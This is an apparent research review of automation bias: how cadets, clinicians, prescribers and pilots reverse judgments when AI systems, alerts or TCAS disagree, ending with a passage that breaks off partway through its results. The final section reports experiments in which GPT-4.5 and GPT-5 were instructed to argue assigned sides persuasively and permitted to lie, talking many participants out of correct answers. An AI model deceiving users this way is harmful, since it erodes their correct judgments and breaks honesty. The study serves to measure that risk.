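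The robot's voice and appearance had much less effect. In Experiment 2, people reversed 67.9% of the time when a humanoid robot disagreed and 68.9% when the objection came from a talking machine with no human features. When the machine only displayed its identification in a text box, the rate was 65.1%, though that machine had explained the task aloud beforehand, so the comparison doesn't remove speech entirely. Repeating the objection also had little effect. People went against their first identification about as often in the final decision, after the robot had spoken again, as in their second identification.

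That leaves the cadets' training, which Kahn and colleagues consider a likely reason for their lower rate, though they say their experiment can't prove it. West Point teaches all its students about military technology and the responsible use of AI. But the cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, and people who are good at a task have less reason to follow advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill, so some of the apparent effect of training may come from ability.

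The surveys' timing also complicates the comparison. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots came into everyday use in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much, because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of AI and the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But they acknowledge that the later date accounts for some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI.

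Familiarity with AI affected switching in the original survey. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, their experience with it and their exposure to the subject into a single index. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to 25% for those with somewhat higher scores, and fell to 16% for those with the highest. They suggest that people who know a little about AI go through a stage of overconfidence in it. If they are right, a public sample from 2025 might have switched more or less often than the 2022 sample, depending on how much people had learned.

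### Decisions about whom to attack and whom to save

After correctly identifying a target, people must still decide whether to attack it, because the attack may also kill civilians. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested such decisions with a replica of an AI system that militaries use for targeting. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, one of the experimenters, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was larger when the strike threatened more collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

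Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no automation bias, which seems to conflict with the drone experiment, but the participants had different tasks. The Israeli participants judged proposed strikes, whereas the drone participants had already given an answer when the robot contradicted them. The drone experiment also had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have deferred to a person even more often. In both studies, people were reluctant to kill on a machine's advice.

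*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) is a field study of reversals in a decision that has no agreed right answer. It followed 62 US military cadets through a three-month course with simulated command exercises. An assistant helped them with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

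At the end of the course, the cadets considered a hypothetical war and chose among five ways to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. The options ranged from losing all the soldiers and no civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to losing all the civilians and no soldiers, with about 4 million. After making a first choice, the cadets read their assistant's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. They chose again, read the opposite recommendation from the same assistant, and made a final choice.

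After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. The totals include any cadets whose first choice already matched the advice. Any change of option counted, and many cadets moved only partway. The median choice went from the second option to the third, while the recommended option was the fifth. The robot and the person had practically the same effect, but with groups this small, the result is also compatible with a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction.

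Explanations that amounted to following the assistant's orders never exceeded 8% of the cadets' responses. Those who changed their choice mostly explained that the new option meant fewer deaths, while many who refused argued that soldiers had accepted the risks of war and civilians had not. Some objected to the source, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The first recommendation gave the cadets a moral reason as well as a machine's opinion. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two because no group received the reason without an attributed source.

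The change rarely lasted. Of the 30 cadets who changed their choice after the first recommendation, 28 changed it again after the second, and 16 of them returned to their original choice. Another 6 cadets, who had resisted the first recommendation, changed their choice after the second. Everyone who changed at this stage chose an option with fewer civilian deaths. In the end, 19 cadets made a choice that was more protective of civilians than their original one, and only one made a less protective choice.

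Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound", in which people return to their own values once something prompts them to. This is hard to confirm because every cadet heard the argument for sparing civilians last, so they may simply have been following the most recent advice. Giving half the cadets the two recommendations in the opposite order could distinguish between these explanations.

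## Clinicians who see a wrong AI reading

The West Point cadets gave way to a wrong AI less often than young civilians did, possibly because the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. Clinicians are a stronger test of whether expertise protects a correct judgment, since they have trained for years in the kind of decision researchers ask them to make. In *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023) repeat a figure from the medical literature that clinicians drop a correct decision for a computer system's wrong one in only about 6% of cases. They don't say which cases the percentage covers, and the figure depends heavily on which cases are counted.

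### Where the 6% comes from

A systematic review in Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), found four studies that recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a computer system. Clinicians replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. The 6% comes from the oldest study, *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999).

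Friedman and colleagues gave 216 people at three US medical centres nine difficult cases each, based on real patients. A third of the participants were medical students. For each case, participants listed possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. They then typed findings from the case into one of two diagnostic programs, which ranked possible diagnoses, and wrote a new list.

The correct diagnosis was on the first list in 764 cases, or 39.5%. People left it off the second list in 117 of these cases, which is 15% of them and 6.0% of all cases. In another 232 cases, they added a correct diagnosis they had first missed, so on balance the programs helped.

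Even the 15% isn't quite a rate of harmful reversals, because Friedman and colleagues counted every correct diagnosis that people dropped, whether or not the program had suggested something else. Some people may also have dropped a correct diagnosis because they thought about the case again, and the study had no comparison group that reconsidered the cases without a program.

The other three studies have the same problem with the denominator. Goddard reports that in one of them, clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before using an information system and 50% afterwards. But they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases, which is about a quarter of the answers they had first got right.

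Goddard also ran an experiment to measure such errors directly. Twenty-six British general practitioners (GPs) chose a prescription for each of 20 fictional patients, saw a simulated system's recommendation, and chose again. The recommendation was wrong for 6 of the 20 patients. Unlike a prescribing alert, the system only offered advice and didn't interrupt the GPs.

The GPs changed a correct prescription to a wrong one 27 times, which is 5% of all 520 decisions, or 17% of the 156 cases with wrong advice. But only half of their first prescriptions were correct. If that was also true of the cases with wrong advice, the GPs changed about a third of the correct prescriptions that the system contradicted. By the same reasoning, they changed 38% of their wrong prescriptions when the system recommended the right one. They therefore accepted good advice only slightly more often than bad advice,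 perhaps because they couldn't reread the case after seeing the recommendation.

### Radiologists who saw the suggestion while judging

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found much larger effects in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

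| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion, inexperienced radiologists rated two or three correctly on average, and very experienced radiologists rated five or six correctly. All three experience groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which could lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women.

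The table doesn't show how often radiologists reversed a decision, because they saw the suggestion while judging and never recorded an independent opinion. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication for radiologists, notes that Dratsch and colleagues didn't compare the results with readings done without the AI. The accuracy of about 80% with correct suggestions is a poor baseline, because those suggestions probably helped. Some of the fall from 80% may therefore reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

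In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the simulated AI made far more errors than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions but can't show how large the effect would be in routine screening.

A smaller experiment that Sánchez describes did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 cases with and without an AI's prompts. They detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they read without it, and 39% when they read with it. With the AI, they therefore missed nearly half of the cancers they could find unaided, even though it had raised no objection and had only failed to flag anything. The experimenters deliberately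 included many cases that the AI got wrong, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate.

The effect may have little to do with AI specifically. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Clinicians who decided first

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues recorded the decisions of 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, and 54 radiography students before and after they saw AI feedback. Each participant viewed three X-ray examinations of an arm or hand, selected at random from a set of 21, and judged whether each image showed a problem such as a fracture. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, followed by its diagnosis and percentage confidence. The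 AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students said they had changed their minds in 32.7% of cases and radiographers in 19.3%. Students also said more often that they had reconsidered but kept their answer. These percentages include cases where the AI agreed with them, so the rates for disagreements alone must be higher.

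The participants' accuracy shows which changes did harm:

| Change in accuracy after all AI feedback | Students | Radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| When the AI was wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |

Before any AI feedback, students were right on 59% of the examinations that the AI got wrong, and radiographers on 69%. The students therefore lost about 16% of their correct answers, and the radiographers about 6%. These are net figures, so a few people may also have switched from wrong to right.

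The evidence that students changed their minds more often than radiographers is stronger than the evidence that they lost more accuracy by doing so. Rainey and colleagues averaged accuracy over examinations. Pooling all the individual decisions instead gives losses of about 6 percentage points for students and 4 for radiographers. The final figures for wrong AI diagnoses also come from only 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, and many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones.

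Dermatologists changed their answers much less often. Küper and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 of them to classify images of skin lesions with an AI's support. When the dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the correct answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%) and made a harmful reversal in the other 14%. Overall, they reversed about 11% of their decisions when the AI disagreed.

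By changing their minds so rarely, the dermatologists avoided some bad advice but also missed most of the good advice. Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. When they disagreed with the AI, it was right more than twice as often as they were, so they would have done better to give way far more often. On average, they relied slightly more on correct advice than on wrong advice, although the pooled counts above don't show this difference. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, who also gave their own reading first, changed their minds even less often, reversing about 5% of the diagnoses the AI disagreed with.

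### Wrong advice from language models

Language models explain their diagnoses in fluent prose, which might make a wrong diagnosis harder to reject than one given without an explanation, although Sánchez found no direct test of this. Qazi and colleagues examined whether doctors who had learned about AI were still vulnerable to wrong diagnoses from a model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

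The 44 physicians in this randomised trial had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group was offered suggestions without errors, while the experimenters inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. The group offered the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

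Because some physicians never consulted ChatGPT, the difference between the groups probably understates the effect on those who read the errors. Comparing the groups also can't show how many physicians gave up a correct diagnosis. The course clearly didn't make physicians immune to wrong advice. It may have reduced the harm, but the study had no untrained group to test this.

People accepted wrong advice more often in a pilot study by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. The participants were 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians, recruited through a paid online panel that didn't verify their credentials. They read 21 short patient descriptions, each with a diagnosis and recommendation that ChatGPT had generated, and accepted or rejected each recommendation. The recommendation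 was deliberately wrong in 11 of the 21 cases.

Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and about 84% of the correct ones, so they weren't simply guessing. After each case they learned whether the recommendation had been right, and they gained or lost points accordingly. The first wrong recommendation followed four correct ones, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Despite the feedback, participants accepted wrong recommendations at least as often over the whole series as at the start, though the later cases may have been harder to judge.

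The participants saw the recommendation together with the case, so the study doesn't show how many had a correct diagnosis to give up. Choudhury and colleagues included nurses because nurses often use decision-support systems, not to test whether they could diagnose patients independently.

Doctors can also underuse a language model that is right. Sánchez describes a trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on complex cases, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test this explanation, and poor prompts could have produced the same result.

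### What experience changes

Experienced clinicians generally reverse their decisions less often. In Goddard's study, GPs with more years in practice changed fewer prescriptions (correlation of −0.61). Küper and colleagues also found that dermatologists with more medical experience relied less on the AI.

The more experienced GPs' resistance to the advice doesn't necessarily reflect better judgment. They prescribed no more accurately than the others, before or after the advice, so they seem to have turned down good advice as well as bad. They also reported no more confidence in their first answers. GPs overall were less confident in the prescriptions they went on to change, rating their confidence at an average of 3.8 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.5 for the prescriptions they kept. The students in the drone experiment showed the same pattern. Certainty about the case at hand may help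 clinicians keep a correct decision, but long experience doesn't always bring that certainty.

Dratsch and colleagues provide the best evidence that experience helps clinicians recognise wrong advice, because their experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions without doing worse when the suggestions were right. The evidence from the pilot study, in which most participants were nurses, is weaker. Participants on average trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, and the gap was 0.7 points larger on a seven-point scale among those with more than ten years' experience. But this result came from an exploratory analysis of trust ratings, and participants often accepted recommendations they trusted less.

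Experts may also benefit less from an AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The less experienced physicians' gains shrank considerably when the models' answers were biased.

No study suggests that experience fully protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. Even the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong. Relying on AI may also weaken the expertise clinicians need to disagree with it. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations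 they did without AI. The comparison covers only three months on each side and doesn't rule out a change in the patients.

### How far the order of advice and judgment explains the spread

Clinicians who had already committed to an answer appear to have resisted wrong advice much better than those who saw it from the start.

| Study | Participants | When they saw the AI's view | Result when it was wrong |
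|---|---|---|---|
| Rainey and colleagues | Radiographers and students | After their own decision | Net loss of about 6% and 16% of correct answers |
| Küper and colleagues | Dermatologists | After their own decision | Gave up 14% of correct answers |
| Goddard | GPs | After their own decision | Gave up about a third of correct answers |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Mostly nurses | With the case | Accepted 50% of recommendations |
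| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | With the case | Rated 55% to 80% of mammograms wrongly |

Much of this contrast arises because the last two rows include people who would have been wrong anyway, while the first three cover only answers that were right to begin with. Goddard's review can be used to estimate how much this matters. It pooled four experiments, three on heart tracings and one on medication orders, that compared clinicians given wrong information by a computer with clinicians who worked without it. Clinicians made the corresponding error in 54% of cases with the wrong information and 42% without it.

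Most of the errors that looked like deference would therefore have happened without the computer. Clinicians working alone avoided the error in 58% of cases, so the extra 12 points of error are a net loss of about a fifth of the judgments that would otherwise have been right. That loss is well within the range for clinicians who decided before seeing the computer's view, even though these clinicians saw it from the start.

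The same calculation requires an assumption for the mammography experiment, because nobody knows how well the radiologists would have done alone. If they would have rated 60% of the 12 mammograms correctly, wrong suggestions reduced the number of correct ratings by about a quarter among the very experienced and by two-thirds among the inexperienced. If the figure was 80%, the reductions were about 43% and 75%. So the most experienced radiologists may have been no more easily swayed than Goddard's GPs, but the inexperienced ones were clearly more easily swayed.

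The order in which people see advice probably can't account for a difference that large. When Fogliato and colleagues varied the order directly, accuracy when the advice was wrong differed by only about 4 percentage points. Inexperience, the run of ten correct suggestions and the rating scale are more likely reasons. Moving to a neighbouring category on that scale may feel like a small concession. Deciding first probably protects correct judgments somewhat, but most of the apparent advantage in the table comes from the different denominators and differences in skill and task.

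## Alerts that object to prescriptions and flight paths

In experiments, clinicians sometimes give up a correct judgment because of a wrong AI reading. They get software alerts about their decisions far more often in everyday prescribing, and they usually override them. Hospital computers log the alerts and the doctors' responses, so the evidence covers millions of real decisions.

### How doctors respond to prescribing alerts

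When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's other medicines, allergies, age and kidney function. It usually applies fixed rules, such as a list of drugs that interact dangerously. If the order breaks a rule, a warning appears on the screen. The doctor can cancel the order, change it so that the warning no longer applies, or override the alert by continuing with the order unchanged. Many systems prompt for a reason, which the doctor can pick from a menu.

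Doctors reverse their decision after roughly 10% to 20% of drug interaction alerts. These alerts appear only when the software objects to a prescription, so the share that doctors accept is a reversal rate. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that doctors override 80% of interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and estimated 90%. Hospitals differ so much that neither average describes a typical hospital.

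*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) compared several types of alert across 23 studies. In most of them, pharmacists or doctors read patients' records and judged whether the overrides were appropriate.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
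| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Patient's age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

The share of appropriate overrides can be high even if doctors don't read the alerts carefully. If they dismissed every alert unread, that share would equal the share of alerts that were wrong or irrelevant. The ranges are wide partly because each study set its own criteria for an appropriate override.

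A doctor who overrides a warning may still act on it. Two of the most common reasons doctors give for overriding are that they will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. A doctor who prescribes the drug but orders extra blood tests has taken some of the advice. But doctors may also choose "will monitor" just to close the window, and we can't tell from the menu entry alone whether they monitored the patient.

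### Why overriding is so common

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted more than 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Inpatient orders produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. Doctors overrode 95% of all the alerts, and for 38% no reason was recorded.

Most alerts are also irrelevant to the patient. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers checked 382 alerts against medical records and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had picked types of alert that doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts was probably higher. Alerts labelled "very severe" can be irrelevant too. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts with that label at a large teaching hospital,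 where doctors overrode 88% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2%. Half of the 38,409 alerts were for the same combination of two kinds of blood thinner.

A busy doctor might stop reading prescription alerts because finding a relevant one takes too long. Suppose 7 of every 100 alerts are relevant, checking an alert takes a minute, and the check always gives the right answer. The doctor would then spend about 14 minutes checking alerts for each relevant one found.

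| What the doctor does with 100 alerts | Sound prescriptions dropped | Risky prescriptions kept | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides all of them | 0 | 7 | None |
| Obeys all of them | 93 | 0 | None |
| Checks each one | 0 | 0 | 100 minutes |

With 7% of alerts relevant, a doctor who overrides every alert does less harm than one who obeys every alert, unless keeping a risky prescription is more than 13 times as harmful as dropping a sound one (93 / 7). Checking each alert is safest, but at one minute per alert, the doctor spends about 14 minutes for each relevant one found. That would rise to 31 minutes if only 3.2% of alerts were relevant and fall to two minutes if half were.

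A doctor who routinely overrides alerts also dismisses the ones that matter. With 40 alerts a day, a doctor who overrides them all saves 40 minutes but ignores about three relevant warnings. Most of these mistakes may do no harm, and the doctor may never hear about those that do, so the doctor sees little reason to change the habit.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after seeing too many. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians miss real dangers. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed way to measure alert fatigue. A high override rate can't establish it, because a doctor who read every alert in the table above would still override 93% of them.

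Better evidence comes from comparing doctors' responses to good and bad alerts. In a study by Nanji and colleagues that Poly and colleagues include, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. The doctors apparently treated both kinds alike, even though the kidney alerts were right far more often.

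Doctors can be more selective about which alerts they override. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Doctors overrode 37% of the 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had a record of taking such painkillers, but 4% when there was none. They also overrode fewer alerts for patients with the more serious form of the genetic variant (30%, compared with 39% for the milder form). These doctors seem to have considered each patient's circumstances, although they may have trusted too much in a patient's earlier use of the drug.

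Removing less useful alerts can also raise the acceptance rate. The primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had screened their interaction alerts to reduce unimportant warnings, and doctors accepted 40% of the remaining alerts, at least twice the pooled averages. The practices may also have differed in other ways, so screening may not explain the whole gap.

### What happens when doctors override a correct alert

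The same study examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. Reviewers considered 158 (32%) inappropriate. In 45 of these cases the drugs carried a risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, and in 26 a risk of heart damage. Fewer studies have measured actual harm, but all five in Poly and colleagues' review that did so found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

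Alerts can still improve prescribing overall, because even a 10% reversal rate adds up to many changed orders. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. The benefit to patients is less certain. Melissa Baysari, a health researcher quoted in Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, says there is limited evidence that alerts change practice or improve outcomes, particularly in hospitals.

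### Collision-avoidance commands in the cockpit

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that tracks nearby aircraft and warns pilots about possible collisions. If the danger grows, it issues a spoken and visual command, called a resolution advisory, to climb, descend, level off or otherwise control vertical speed. TCAS is designed on the assumption that pilots will begin to respond within five seconds.

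These commands are rare. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, found one for every 6,567 flight hours in the busy airspace of western and central Europe. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years. Pilots must obey the command immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025), a page from BAZL, the Swiss civil aviation authority.

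Even so, pilots often don't respond as the rule requires. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), written for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used a year of radar data to study compliance. By a strict standard that makes no allowance for the time needed to react and change course, pilots had correctly followed only 38% of commands after eight seconds, and 34% of the aircraft were moving the wrong way. An aircraft that was climbing when the command came may still be climbing eight seconds later, even if its pilots are slowing the climb.

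Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second measure that allows for reaction time and the limits on how quickly an aircraft should change its vertical speed. It is a much better indicator of whether pilots accepted the command.

| Response after eight seconds | Climb or descend (270 commands) | Level off (624) | All (894) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 31% | 65% | 55% |
| Right direction, but too weak | 39% | 28% | 31% |
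| Right direction, but too strong | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| No detectable response | 23% | 2% | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 3% | 0% | 1% |

About 90% of the responses were in the right direction, although many were too weak. This isn't quite a reversal rate, because some commands match what pilots were about to do anyway. For instance, many level-off commands go to aircraft that are climbing or descending quickly toward an assigned altitude where they would have levelled off.

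A closer equivalent is a case where an aircraft was descending when TCAS commanded a climb, or climbing when it commanded a descent. In 69 of 81 such cases (85%), the pilots at least began to change their vertical speed in the commanded direction within eight seconds. Some may only have been levelling off as planned, so the true reversal rate could be lower.

Pilots in level flight responded much less often. In 24 of 38 cases (63%), radar showed no response to a command to climb or descend. These pilots may have been reluctant to leave the altitude air traffic control had assigned, or they may have seen the other aircraft and judged it no threat. Radar can't show the reason, but pilots also failed to follow commands at high altitudes, where they are less likely to see the other aircraft in time.

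### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend quickly. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, the BFU, uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed.

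The Tupolev's crew began to descend at 21:34:56. In the same second, their TCAS commanded them to climb, and the Boeing's TCAS commanded its pilots to descend, which they did. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight said, "It says: climb." The captain answered, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller.

The pilot flying the Tupolev then pulled back on the controls, and the descent briefly stopped getting steeper. But a second later the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS commands, repeated the instruction to descend. The crew acknowledged it and descended faster. When TCAS commanded a steeper climb, the copilot objected again. The aircraft collided eight seconds later, 36 seconds after the first TCAS command, killing all 71 people on board.

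The Tupolev's crew heard the alert to climb, discussed it and continued to descend. They had already started their descent, and the air traffic controller, who had authority over the flight, had told them twice to descend. They also had no clear rule for what to do when an alert and a controller conflicted. BFU found that the international and national rules and the manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes of the accident.

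### Why pilots comply more often than prescribers

The contrast between pilots and prescribers probably has several causes. A collision warning is more urgent than most drug alerts, and obeying it usually requires only a small change of altitude. Pilots also train for these commands. The two kinds of system differ so much that researchers can't isolate any single cause from field data.

Formal authority doesn't seem to be enough to make people reverse a decision. Doctors overrode 88% of alerts despite the "very severe" label. When pharmacists in the same hospital reviewed the overrides and objected to a few of them, doctors accepted 79% of their recommendations. Doctors may listen more to a colleague, but the pharmacists had also filtered out the irrelevant warnings, so their objections were rare and usually worth considering.

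False alarms can weaken compliance in the cockpit too. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) attributes pilots' poor responses to a high rate of false alarms combined with the pilots' own aims. Pilots receive many level-off commands even when controllers have kept the aircraft properly apart. Airbus has responded with one function that reduces the number of commands in crowded airspace and another that helps crews follow the rest.

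Requiring crews to obey TCAS is especially useful when two aircraft receive commands at once. TCAS tells one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, which works only if both crews comply. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew obeyed and descended into the path of an aircraft whose crew had not obeyed. Even a crew that judges the situation well therefore needs to know what the other crew will do.

Prescribing doesn't require the coordination that flying does, and a rule that doctors must obey alerts would force them to act on many wrong ones. One hospital alert came close to this by making it very hard to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. The alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

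## Conversations in which a language model argues against an answer

Unlike a prescribing alert, which gives the same short warning however the doctor responds, a language model can give reasons, answer counterarguments and try a different argument if the first one fails. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such arguments change people's answers over a series of conversations. In the last conversation of each series, people gave up their answer between 21% and 95% of the time, depending mainly on how sure they had been and whether they had learned how often the adviser was right.

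### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). Jones and colleagues chose questions that people often get wrong, and participants in the first two experiments answered about half of them correctly.

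Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again after each conversation. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The experimenters assigned it a side on every question, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. Participants didn't know this, but the experimenters warned them that the adviser might not always be correct. Conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, with about six messages.

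The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In every group, it disagreed with the participant in two of the four. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, so the share of participants who adopted its answer is a reversal rate. Only some participants received feedback after each conversation.

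The table shows the reversal rates in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Average confidence in the first answer | Feedback | Adviser had been right 4 times | Right twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

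### People who were unsure of their answer

In Experiment 1, 123 students received feedback, and the fifth conversation was about a question on which they had been especially unsure. Overall, 79% reversed their answer. Some of them might have switched anyway, because a person who is only guessing may guess differently the second time. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as

chance of switching = (1 − confidence) / 2

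so someone with no confidence would switch half the time and someone who was certain never would. The average for these students was 40%, about half the observed rate.

The students learned from the feedback. When the adviser was always wrong, they sided with it in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation but only 35% in the fourth. The rate rose to 61% in the fifth, probably because they were much less sure of their answer there. People who have little idea of the answer may follow an adviser even after seeing it be wrong four times in a row.

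Students were also more likely to follow wrong advice when the adviser had a good track record. Of the 24 students whose adviser had been right four times and then argued against a correct answer, 23 gave that answer up. Across all groups, accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, but average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 other students and no feedback. About 90% reversed their final answer, in the fifth conversation, and they did so equally often whether the adviser had always been right or always wrong. Even without feedback, the students had some clues about the adviser's accuracy. In the first four conversations, which were about questions they had felt sure of, they sided with the always-right adviser in 83% of disagreements and with the always-wrong one in 53%. Afterwards, they also rated the always-right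 adviser as making fewer mistakes.

Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments, by contrast, people estimating the dates of historical events could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. People can recognize a poor adviser from a wildly wrong date, but they may find a wrong answer plausible when it comes with a fluent explanation.

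### Giving up a confident, correct answer

Experiment 3 tested whether a model could persuade people who were both right and sure of it. For each of 420 students, the final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The advice always favored a wrong answer, so every reversal was harmful. Some students had a conversation with the model, while others only saw a message stating, without reasons, that the wrong answer was correct. The conversation persuaded 42% of students to give up their correct answer, compared with 17% for the message.

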